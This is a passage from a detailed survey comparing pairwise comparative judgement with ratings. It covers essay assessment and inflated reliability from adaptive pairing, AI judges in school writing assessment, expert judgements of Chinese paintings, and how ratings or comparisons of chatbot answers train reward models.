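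Kimbell reports that Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found a similar problem when two teams of real judges separately compared the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics assessment that used the same software, the SSR was around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. A high SSR from adaptive pairing may therefore be accurate or badly inflated, and it is impossible to tell which from the SSR alone.

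### A test with 150 English essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore ran a test with real essays. They used 150 essays from an English GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Eighteen examiners compared them in adaptive pairs, and 16 others compared them in random pairs. Each essay appeared in about 14 adaptive and 13 random comparisons. The examiners from the adaptive study also compared nearly every possible pair from a subset of 20 essays. (The researchers excluded one of them, who had averaged one second per decision.)

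The SSR was 0.97 for adaptive pairing, 0.82 when examiners judged all pairs of the subset, and 0.70 for random pairing. Bramley and Vitello later revised the last two figures to 0.84 and 0.72, and presented 0.84 as the adaptive scale's reliability after correction for inflation. Adaptive pairing may therefore still have been more reliable than random pairing, but by much less than the difference between 0.97 and 0.70.

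The scores were also stretched, with a standard deviation of 4.65 from the adaptive pairs alone but only 1.52 when the researchers combined all the comparisons. On the adaptive scale, an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99% of the time, compared with 82% on the combined scale. Hamilton and Tawn point out that the SSR was higher for the adaptive results alone than for all the results together, although more evidence should make a scale more reliable.

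If scores from adaptive pairs contain much less error than scores from random pairs, they should also predict other results better. Vitello and Bramley found that the random-pair scores correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found the same pattern with other English assessments. The correlation with marks for work done in school was 0.57 for random pairs and 0.51 for adaptive pairs. If adaptive pairing had really raised reliability from 0.72 to 0.97, its correlation should have been about 0.66. With only 128 pupils, the difference between 0.57 and 0.51 could be due to chance, so it does not show that random pairing is better.

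### Corrected methods

Kimbell describes a correction that Rangel-Smith and Lynch published in 2018 for the software used by Digital Assess. It requires paired scripts to be 1.5 to 2.5 apart, instead of about 0.67. They also advise against trusting the SSR until judges have completed at least 12 to 15 rounds. In 2020, Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using.

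The information formula suggests that little of the benefit remains. A pair with a gap of 1.5 gives about 60% of the maximum information, and a pair with a gap of 2.5 gives only 28%. If the scripts' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs would give about 50% on average. Adaptive pairing helps more when quality varies widely, because random pairing then wastes many comparisons on pairs with an obvious winner. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations of such conditions, adaptive pairing reached a reliable result about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

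The software is now part of RM Compare. In *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, its makers cite a study of spoken language in which high SSR values accompanied strong split-half reliability. This account comes from a vendor, but split-half reliability is a better check than the SSR alone. No More Marking's *Reliability* guidance calls the SSR "contentious" and recommends reporting it beside the correlation between scores from two independent groups of judges. If each group also judges different pairs, chance results will raise the scores of different scripts in each group, and the correlation will fall.

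Hamilton and Tawn propose a statistical correction for bias in the estimated scores. It treats the estimates as if they were true, simulates the assessment many times with the same pairing rules, and measures how far the simulated scores differ from the original estimates. It then subtracts that difference from the original estimates. In tests on simulated data, this removed almost all the bias. They could not apply it to the 150 essays because the exact pairing rules were not available.

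The latest proposal comes from Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, including Wheadon (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Their software estimates a range of plausible values for every score and uses these ranges to choose the next pair, but picks some pairs at random. The random pairs make it possible to prove that the scores approach the right values as comparisons accumulate. The proof does not show how accurate the scores are after the 10 or 20 comparisons per script that a school can manage, and the experiments used simulated judges.

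No More Marking stopped work on its adaptive system because of the concerns about inflation. It asks schools to make enough judgements for each script to appear in 20 comparisons. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews earlier results and gives average reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.91 for more than 55,000 scripts by primary pupils whose teachers used the company's method. Schools can evidently reach high reliability without adaptive pairing.

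Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that 10 comparisons per item are generally enough. They consider the SSR a usable substitute for agreement between judges, but recommend a minimum of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Ten comparisons are not always enough to reach that level. The 150 GCSE essays reached an SSR of only 0.72 after 13 random comparisons each, and the review mentions 35 essays by learners of English that also reached 0.72 after about 20.

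### Whether comparing helps, or only having more judges

One examiner usually marks each script in an ordinary exam, but in comparative judgement a dozen or more people may judge it, and a statistical model combines their decisions. Benton and Gallacher asked whether the advantage of comparative judgement comes from comparing scripts or just from more judgements and better statistics.

They could test this because 17 other examiners had each marked the same 150 GCSE essays. For every random pair in the comparison study, they looked up one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. This produced a set of artificial comparisons with the same pairs and number of judgements as the real ones. They then checked how well each method's scores correlated with the pupils' results elsewhere.

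| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English work done in school | Correlation with English literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 min | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Artificial pairs, from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 min | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 min | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
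| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 min | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 min | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjusted marks correct for how harsh each examiner was and how much of the mark range they used. This correction alone closed almost half the gap between a single mark and random pairs.

The artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not improve examiners' judgement. The result is more striking because the examiners who gave the marks had never marked this exam paper before, while those who compared the essays were experienced with it. It also fits Shah and colleagues' finding that comparing had a small advantage over scoring for advertising taglines and search results.

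However, a real comparison of two essays took only 3.5 minutes, while marking both would take about 14. Examiners who compared essays therefore made equally useful decisions in a quarter of the time. They lost this advantage because a comparison records only which essay was judged better, while marks also show by how much. Two adjusted marks per essay did at least as well as 13 comparisons and took 14 minutes per essay instead of 23.5.

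The estimate of seven minutes per mark is rough because it comes from a questionnaire in which examiners said how long they took to mark this essay and a shorter one together. But two marks would take as long as the comparisons only if each mark took almost 12 minutes.

The speed of comparison matters more. No More Marking reports that teachers now take 27 to 34 seconds per decision. If each script appeared in 13 comparisons of 30 seconds, judging would take little more than three minutes per script, because each comparison covers two scripts. That is less time than it took to mark a script once in Benton and Gallacher's study. Benton and Gallacher were sceptical of an earlier report of 23 seconds per decision, because judges would have to read two 500-word essays at almost 3,000 words per minute. Judges may manage such speeds if the scripts are shorter or familiar from earlier pairs.

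Other evidence favours comparison. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* cites a study by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which found that comparison was as accurate as double marking and took half the time. The number of judges therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy. The time saved depends on how long the scripts are and how carefully judges read them.

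### AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking first tried having a language model mark pieces of writing one at a time. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the model made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with teachers, so the company had it compare pieces instead. The model's decisions are combined with teachers' decisions to build a single scale. The company recommends that the model make 90% of the decisions, so that teachers judge each script twice and the model judges it 18 times (*AI-enhanced Comparative Judgement*).

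An early trial covered 5,251 pupils aged 11 to 12. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 teacher decisions. The AI made every decision twice to cancel out any bias from a script's position.

In a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces, the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions. No More Marking describes this as similar to the usual agreement between teachers. But in the early trial, No More Marking gave 87% as a fairly typical figure for teachers, so the AI may agree with them slightly less than they agree with each other. Most disagreements were about similar scripts. In half of them, the scripts differed by 15 points or less on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and in only 324 did they differ by more than 80 points.

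Agreement depends on how different the items are, as with the difficult words in the study by Gooding and colleagues. This makes it hard to interpret the lower agreement of 77% for history, which No More Marking reports in *Updates from our AI assessment projects*. The AI may be worse at judging historical knowledge, or the roughly 4,000 history essays may have been closer in quality.

Correlations with separate assessments are better evidence. In the early trial, 2,297 pupils had also taken a similar assessment the previous September, and their two scores correlated at 0.65. Two earlier assessments judged only by teachers had correlated at 0.58. Marks the company had previously produced with AI correlated at only 0.5 with another assessment, whereas it usually sees 0.7 or more when people make comparisons.

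In a Year 3 assessment (ages seven to eight), nearly half the schools chose to use AI judges. The average score was 493 in both groups of schools, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The company does not know why. Less random error would narrow the spread of scores, but so would a failure to recognise the best and worst writing. Because the schools chose their own method, the equal averages do not prove that the AI judges were as strict as human judges.

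These are the provider's own figures, and Benton and Gallacher's question applies to them too. A scale based on 20 comparisons per script has an advantage over one based on a single mark, whoever the judge is. No More Marking says in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the biggest improvement came from cheaper models, which let it have each piece judged many times.

By February 2026, the company had assessed nearly half a million pieces and said it had not yet found a major disagreement in which the AI judge was wrong. It did find errors in the AI transcription of pupils' handwriting, which takes place before judging. The transcription sometimes makes better sense than the original, so a pupil may get credit for something they did not write. The company says it has a system for catching these errors.

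### Independent tests of AI marks and comparisons

Some outside research also strongly favours comparison. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had language models compare essays and converted the comparisons into scores. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) quotes one of their results, for a small model from Meta on essays by learners of English. Agreement with human scores, measured by a kappa that penalises large errors most, was 0.633 when the model compared essays and 0.021 when it marked them directly.

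However, a value of 0.021 is close to chance, so this model was unusually bad at giving marks. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a GPT model's marks reached 0.39 on the same essay collection. Adding measures of the language, such as vocabulary, raised the figure to 0.62, about the same as for the comparisons.

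To test how well newer models give marks, Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities without seeing any marked examples. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best version on the rest.

At Cambridge, the best model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks. Correlations between human markers of comparable work range from 0.47 to 0.93, so this model did about as well as some of them. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, agreement fell to the bottom of that range or below it. The model that did best at Cambridge ranked the work least well at Manchester Metropolitan, so good results at one university did not show which model would work at another.

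All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Stretching the marks would correct this, and comparisons would avoid it. But the low rank correlations at two universities show that the models also ranked assignments differently from the human markers, which stretching would not fix. The study did not test whether comparisons would have improved the ranking.

Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably help either, because the models tended to make the same errors. Repeated errors can be a problem for AI comparisons too. Eighteen decisions by one model can average out random mistakes, but not a preference that affects all 18. Corsi and colleagues found that the models gave more credit for features of the language than human markers did. If a model has the same bias when comparing essays, more comparisons will only make the biased ranking more consistent.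 Teachers' decisions are therefore a useful check even when they make up only 10% of the total.

Human marks can also be a poor standard. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers of physics essays barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.054. Showing a model examples of marked essays brought its marks closer to the human average but did not improve its ranking of the essays, so reporting only the average error would have made this look like progress.

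Direct scoring has done better in other cases. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment* presents an automated scorer for learners' spoken English that agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than a single rater did. One rater's scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with that consensus.

RM Compare also describes a 2026 study by Alzarahni and colleagues, in which people and language models compared 90 Arabic essays. The company concludes that models are very good at comparing but still need human checks. Because the people and the models both compared the essays, agreement between them does not show that comparing works better than marking. A fair test would have the same recent model mark and compare the same essays, using the same amount of computation for each method. It would then check both sets of scores against the pupils' other results.

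Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks its regulations, so good agreement would not be enough for AI to replace examiners in England. No More Marking is now working on assessments that combine several questions, as GCSEs do.

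## Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

In PPAINT, a study of Chinese paintings, the same experts rated and compared the same paintings, whereas some examiners marked the 150 GCSE essays and others compared them. The painting experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating, but they made about twelve comparisons for every rating, and the comparisons took about 15 times as long. The study also shows how a few dependable ratings can give a comparative scale the fixed points it lacks.

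### The same paintings in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, selected 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies took part, five for each category. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, which produced 3,750 ratings.

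After two days' rest, the same experts compared pairs of these paintings on each of the five dimensions, choosing the better painting or calling a tie. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, which produced 45,900 comparisons.

To give ratings a fair chance, Zhao and colleagues had the experts first study other paintings that illustrated each score, and the experts could look at these again at any time. But all the experts rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that this familiarity may have affected the results. Having half the experts compare first would have reduced the problem.

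### How far the experts agreed

The main measure of agreement is Kendall's W, which shows how similarly a group of people rank the same items. For each painting, one adds up the ranks it received from all the experts. If the experts agree, the best painting has a very low sum and the worst a very high one. If they rank at random, the sums are all similar. The formula is

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

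Here m is the number of experts, n is the number of paintings, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each painting's rank sum and the average rank sum. Suppose two experts rank four paintings 1, 2, 3, 4 and a third ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. The rank sums are 4, 5, 10 and 11, with an average of 7.5, so S is 37 and W is 444 / 540, or 0.82.

W is 1 for perfect agreement, but it does not correct for chance. Five experts who ranked at random would have a W of about 0.2 on average.

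To calculate W, the researchers ranked the paintings by each expert's ratings, then used Elo to build a second ranking from the same expert's comparisons. These are the averages over the 15 combinations of category and dimension, with the total working time:

| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Spearman's correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Split-half correlation | 0.836 | 0.757 |
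| Fleiss' kappa for single pairs of paintings | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total working time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

The split-half figures come from dividing the five experts at random into two groups and correlating the groups' rankings. Comparisons had a higher W than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective dimensions such as artistic conception.

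The small number of scores is a likely cause of the lower W for ratings. With 50 paintings and five scores, many paintings must share a rank, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of ratings. The experts also differed in strictness, with average ratings from 2.30 to 3.65, but this does not explain the lower W because W depends only on rankings.

### Twelve comparisons for every rating

On each dimension, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. Random errors partly cancel out over 24 comparisons, so the rankings built from comparisons had an advantage that came from the number of judgements rather than the format.

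Neither of Zhao and colleagues' controls equalises the number of judgements, although they state that the advantage remains once that number is equal. One control converts the ratings into comparisons, so that a painting rated 4 beats one rated 3 and equal ratings count as a tie. Each expert then has 612 results in both formats, but the results from ratings still come from only 50 ratings per dimension. The other control varies the number of experts, but each expert still contributes 612 comparisons or 50 ratings.

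The converted ratings can still be used to test single comparisons instead of rankings built from many. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to a fixed number of annotators. Observed agreement is the share of expert pairs that give the same answer, and chance agreement depends on how often the group uses each answer. Kappa was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. It was higher for real comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations.

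Some of the advantage therefore remains, but it is modest. Part of it may come from the five-point scale, since an expert who gives two paintings a 3 may still prefer one of them. A finer scale might have recorded that preference.

More ratings per expert might close the gap in the rankings as well. If errors are random, the correlation between two experts' ratings equals the correlation between their underlying opinions multiplied by the correlation between one expert's repeated ratings of the same paintings. If the correlation between repeated ratings is 0.84 or lower, averaging enough of them would raise the agreement between experts from 0.621 to at least 0.739, the figure for comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had each expert rate ten paintings twice but report repeat results only for comparisons, where experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time.

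Adding experts would also make the ratings more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, nine experts who rated the paintings would produce a ranking about as reliable as five who compared them. At the recorded speeds, the nine would need about 4 hours per category, while the five needed 36. Comparing could still be better if specialists are scarce but have plenty of time.

The experts may also have compared more pairs than necessary. Before settling on 612 pairs, the researchers had an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compare all 1,225. A ranking from half of its answers correlated at 0.986 with the full ranking, and the correlation had levelled off well before half. But experts may be less consistent than one model, so this result does not show how few pairs they could have judged.

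Researchers could use the published data to find out which method produces the higher W when each expert makes equal numbers of ratings and comparisons. They could draw 50 comparisons at random for each expert and dimension, build new rankings and recalculate W. Each painting would then appear in only about two comparisons, so ratings might well produce the higher W.

### What a comparative score leaves open

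If comparisons give a landscape an Elo score of 1,700, that score alone does not show whether the painting is good, how much better it is than one scoring 1,500, or whether it is better than a flower painting scoring 1,650.

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) explains that researchers usually set one item's score to zero and choose a unit, such as the score difference at which 75% of people prefer the better item. The zero is a convention, and uncertainty in the other scores grows with their distance from that item.

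The scale's unit describes how often people prefer one item to another, not how much better it is. If one panel judges more consistently than another, the same difference in quality will span more units on that panel's scale. In PPAINT, each category had its own experts, and nobody compared a landscape with a flower painting. The comparisons alone therefore give three unconnected scales for each dimension.

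### How ratings fix the scale

To connect the scales, Zhao and colleagues use some of the rated paintings as anchors. For each combination of category and dimension, they look for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those whose ratings vary least between experts. Some combinations have only three suitable anchors in total. The target Elo scores for adjacent levels are 400 points apart, so if level 3 is at 1,500, level 2 is at 1,100 and level 4 is at 1,900.

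Every painting starts with a score of 1,500, and the software goes through all the comparisons 150 times. In the chess version of Elo, a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning, so a landscape at 1,680 that beats another painting at 1,480 gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 7.7 points. A tie would count as half a win and lower the landscape's score by about 8.3 points. The multiplier of 32 shrinks slightly on each pass so that the scores settle, and it is only 6 when one of the paintings is an anchor.

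After each pass, the software moves every anchor 15% of the way back to its target. A level 3 anchor that has risen to 1,560 drops to 1,551. The other paintings' scores gradually adjust to the anchors through the comparisons that connect them.

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, then converts each final Elo score q to the 1-to-5 scale:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

The researchers fit a and b to the anchors from all 15 combinations but do not report the values. If the curve passed exactly through the three targets above, a would be ln 3 / 400 and b would be −1,500 × a. A landscape that finished at 1,700, halfway between levels 3 and 4 in Elo points, would then score 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−0.55), or 3.54. A painting at 1,900 would score 4, but one at 2,300 would score only 4.6 because the curve flattens as it approaches 5.

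One curve serves all the categories, so a landscape and a flower painting with the same score are equally good only if the panels apply the same standard. Close agreement among the five landscape experts does not show that the flower experts are equally strict, and no expert or painting appeared in more than one category. Zhao and colleagues accept that the anchors define a scale agreed by these experts, not a universal one.

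Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example of this problem from LIVE, a popular dataset of distorted images. People had rated each type of distortion in a separate session, and the scores from different sessions did not match. LIVE's creators had to collect new ratings for images from all seven sessions to align the scores. One panel could link PPAINT's three categories in a similar way by rating a few paintings from each.

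In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Perez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues had already proposed a method that places ratings and comparisons on one scale and can merge existing datasets.

### How the Davidson model handles ties

As a check on Elo, Zhao and colleagues built a second scale with the Davidson model, a version of Bradley-Terry from 1970 that allows ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain how it works. Each item has a strength α, which is e raised to the power of its score. The probabilities of the three possible results are in the proportions

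A wins : B wins : tie = α_A : α_B : δ × √(α_A × α_B)

The number δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong items tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), so when δ is 1, a win for either item and a tie each have a probability of one third. If δ is still 1 but A is nine times as strong as B, then A wins, B wins and ties occur in the ratio 9 : 1 : 3, or 69%, 8% and 23% of the time. Leaving out ties, A wins nine times for every win by B, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

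Ties are informative because they are most likely between items of equal strength. When every pair of items is compared equally often, the Davidson model ranks the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies the model to preference data for training language models.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk generally advise against offering ties, because they complicate the analysis. In PPAINT, for example, some experts never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. PPAINT's model does not give each expert a separate δ, so it treats a tie from someone who rarely calls one the same as a tie from someone who often does. But banning ties can force arbitrary choices, as the neurologists' frequent stacking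 of patient videos suggests.

### What the anchors changed

With anchors, the Elo and Davidson scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the 1-to-5 scale. When Zhao and colleagues stopped pulling the anchors towards their targets, the average difference rose to 0.282. The two methods' rankings were almost identical in both cases, correlating at 0.9951 with anchors and 0.9993 without.

The 0.157 measures the difference between the two methods, not the error in either one. Both use the same comparisons and anchors, so one would expect them to agree fairly well. The improvement also depends on the settings. In an earlier version with 1,200 Elo points between anchor levels and a separate curve for each combination, the average difference was 0.241, not much better than without anchors. The researchers tried several distances between levels and adopted 400 after checking how well the two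 methods agreed. A stronger test would leave out some anchors and check whether the finished scale put them at the levels the experts had given them.

Zhao and colleagues also used comparisons to train an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, without human labels. The model compared unlabelled paintings, and the researchers converted its choices into scores from 1 to 5, then trained it on those scores. Its rank correlation with the experts' combined scale rose from 0.504 to 0.709.

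A version trained on majority votes among its own comparisons reached 0.628. It learned much of the order but scored most paintings too high, averaging 4.27 compared with 2.95 on the experts' scale. The version trained on converted scores averaged 2.84.

That close match partly depends on the assumption that a collection contains both poor and good paintings. Without human ratings to serve as anchors, the conversion always places the lowest painting at about 1.2 and the highest at about 4.8, even in a collection of masterpieces. The assumption suited the 150 test paintings, which were chosen to include good, medium and poor work.

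### A small test with image captions

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had the same people use both formats, but on different items. Eight participants answered ten questions in each of three tasks. They rated how well a caption described an image, chose which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and chose the better of two captions for one image. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, leaving out equal ratings.

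| | Ratings | Two images | Two captions, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa between participants | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average gap in quality, on a 1-to-5 scale | 1.39 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| Average time per question | 10.16 s | 9.45 s | 9.52 s |

The gaps come from ratings in the dataset that supplied the captions. For the rating task, the gap is the average over all pairs of the ten items. Kappa was highest in the task with the widest gaps, where most choices were easy. In that task, seven of the eight participants gave identical answers to all ten questions, and the eighth differed on two.

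The captions for one image are better evidence in favour of comparison, because participants agreed more about them even though they were closer in quality than the rated items. But each task had only ten questions, so one or two unusual items could have changed the result.

Comparing was not clearly faster than rating. Only five of the eight participants were faster when comparing two images than when rating, and four when comparing two captions. Most of the difference in the averages comes from one participant, who took 18 seconds per rating. Without that person, the averages are 9.0 seconds for ratings and 8.9 and 9.1 seconds for the two kinds of comparison.

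Minni and colleagues recognise that the advantage is not significant, but still conclude that comparisons are faster. They argue that participants had to read twice as much to compare, so the decision itself must have taken less time. They also cite a related study of art, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. The PPAINT experts took longer to compare than to rate, spending about 42 seconds on each pair and 34 seconds on each single painting, including pauses.

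## People who rated and compared the same chatbot answers

People's judgements of chatbot answers serve as training data, so the format of those judgements can affect how the chatbot behaves. Two research teams collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. In a 2023 study, different people did the rating and the comparing, and raters saw one answer at a time. The ratings and comparisons often disagreed. In a 2024 study, the same people did both with two answers in view. Their ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, and models trained on either format were about equally accurate.

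### How judgements train a chatbot

A developer has a chatbot write several answers to each of many questions, and people judge some of them. They can't judge every answer the chatbot writes during training, so the developer trains a second language model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a number. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high numbers. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the developer uses the one with the highest number.

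Training a reward model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the judgements. For ratings from 1 to 7, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, convert each rating to a number a between 0 and 1. If the reward model outputs f, then

loss for a rating = (σ(f) − a)², where σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

The function σ turns any output into a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.8 and the model outputs 0, σ(f) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.09.

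For a pair, the reward model scores both answers. If the preferred answer gets the score r₁ and the rejected one r₂, then

loss for a pair = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, since σ(r₁ − r₂) is the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1.10 higher, the probability is 75% and the loss is 0.29. The formula does not cover ties, so developers usually discard them. As in PPAINT, the scores have no fixed zero without anchors. Other losses exist for rankings of several answers and for thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels.

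### How often the two formats disagreed

Bansal and colleagues used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers as 500 pairs and picked the better answer in each pair or called a tie. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, for about 42,000 pairs. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

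The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie, and checked whether the result matched the direct comparison. It differed for 59.4% of pairs when people judged and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But "differed" includes every case in which one format gave a tie and the other a winner:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
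|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Rating and comparing produced opposite winners for only about one pair in seven when people judged, and one in eleven when GPT-3.5 did. Many of GPT-3.5's ties do not mean that it judged the answers equally good. Its instructions for comparing required it to choose one answer. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed, so 47% of comparisons ended in a tie because the order of the answers swayed the model.

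The formats still do not agree well when ties are left out. Where both produced a winner, the winners were opposite in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Cohen's kappa between the formats, calculated from the full tables, is 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

People who use the same format also disagree. As a rough measure of this, Bansal and colleagues' study checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between people's ratings and comparisons is 63.1%. The two figures are not fully equivalent, because the second compares the combined judgements of several people on each side, which should contain less random error. The format may therefore have had some effect, but ordinary disagreement between people could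 account for much of the 59.4%.

### Evaluation can favour the format used in training

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new questions. Judges compared the picked answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, to measure how often the picked answers won.

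When people compared the answers directly, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people instead rated each answer alone, the gains were 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model. Comparisons therefore appear to be much better training data than ratings under the first evaluation, but almost no different under the second.

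The researchers describe this as each model doing better in the format it was trained on, but a gap of 0.7 points on 553 questions could easily be due to chance. When people judged the answers, the model trained on comparisons did clearly better in one evaluation and nearly tied in the other.

The pattern is more symmetrical in an additional test with smaller reward models, where GPT-3.5 judged the results. Its comparisons favoured the model trained on comparisons (47.3% against 43.9%), and its ratings favoured the one trained on ratings (47.7% against 42.0%). However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model had learned to predict the same judge's feedback in the format that later favoured it.

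When Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the pairwise loss, each model still did better in its own format, so the different loss functions do not explain the result. To find out which kind of data works better, a developer therefore has to evaluate the chatbots in both formats or use a measure that depends on neither, such as whether the answers are correct.

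### Why comparing can change the verdict

Noise would often make a rating and a comparison of the same quality disagree, but more judgements in each format would bring them closer together. Psychologists have also found differences that more judgements would not remove. In a 1999 review, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see several options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see one option alone. People sometimes prefer one of two options in separate evaluation and the other in joint evaluation.

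*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) repeats a well-known example from an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who see only one dictionary value the new-looking one more, but people who see both value the larger one more.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, explains such reversals by how easy each attribute is to judge on its own. A torn cover on a dictionary is obviously bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. People who rate items separately therefore give more weight to attributes that are easy to judge alone, even if others matter more.

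Comparison can correct a mistake. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge two dinnerware sets, one with 24 intact pieces and the other with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People judged the smaller set more favourably when they saw only one of the two, but the larger set more favourably when they saw both.

Later studies support the effect, though it does not always reverse people's preference. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated an experiment in which people offered salaries to two programmers, one with 70 completed projects and average grades, the other with 10 projects and excellent grades. In separate evaluation, people offered more to the programmer with better grades. In joint evaluation, the gap disappeared but did not reverse. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports a full reversal. People who saw only one charity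 gave about 60% more if it had low overheads than if it was the more effective one. People who saw both gave three times as much to the more effective charity.

*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews evidence that when people judge options together, they take longer, compare the options attribute by attribute and rely less on their feelings.

For chatbots, this suggests that a person who reads one answer can easily judge whether it is fluent and polite, but may not notice that an important step is missing or a date is wrong. A second answer that includes the step or gives a different date makes the problem visible. Comparison may also exaggerate small differences that would never matter to a user, who normally sees only one answer.

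The formats differ both in how many answers people see at once and in the task, which is either choosing an answer or giving it a number. In classic experiments with gambles, people often choose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* finds that these reversals persist when people can compare the bets more easily while pricing them.

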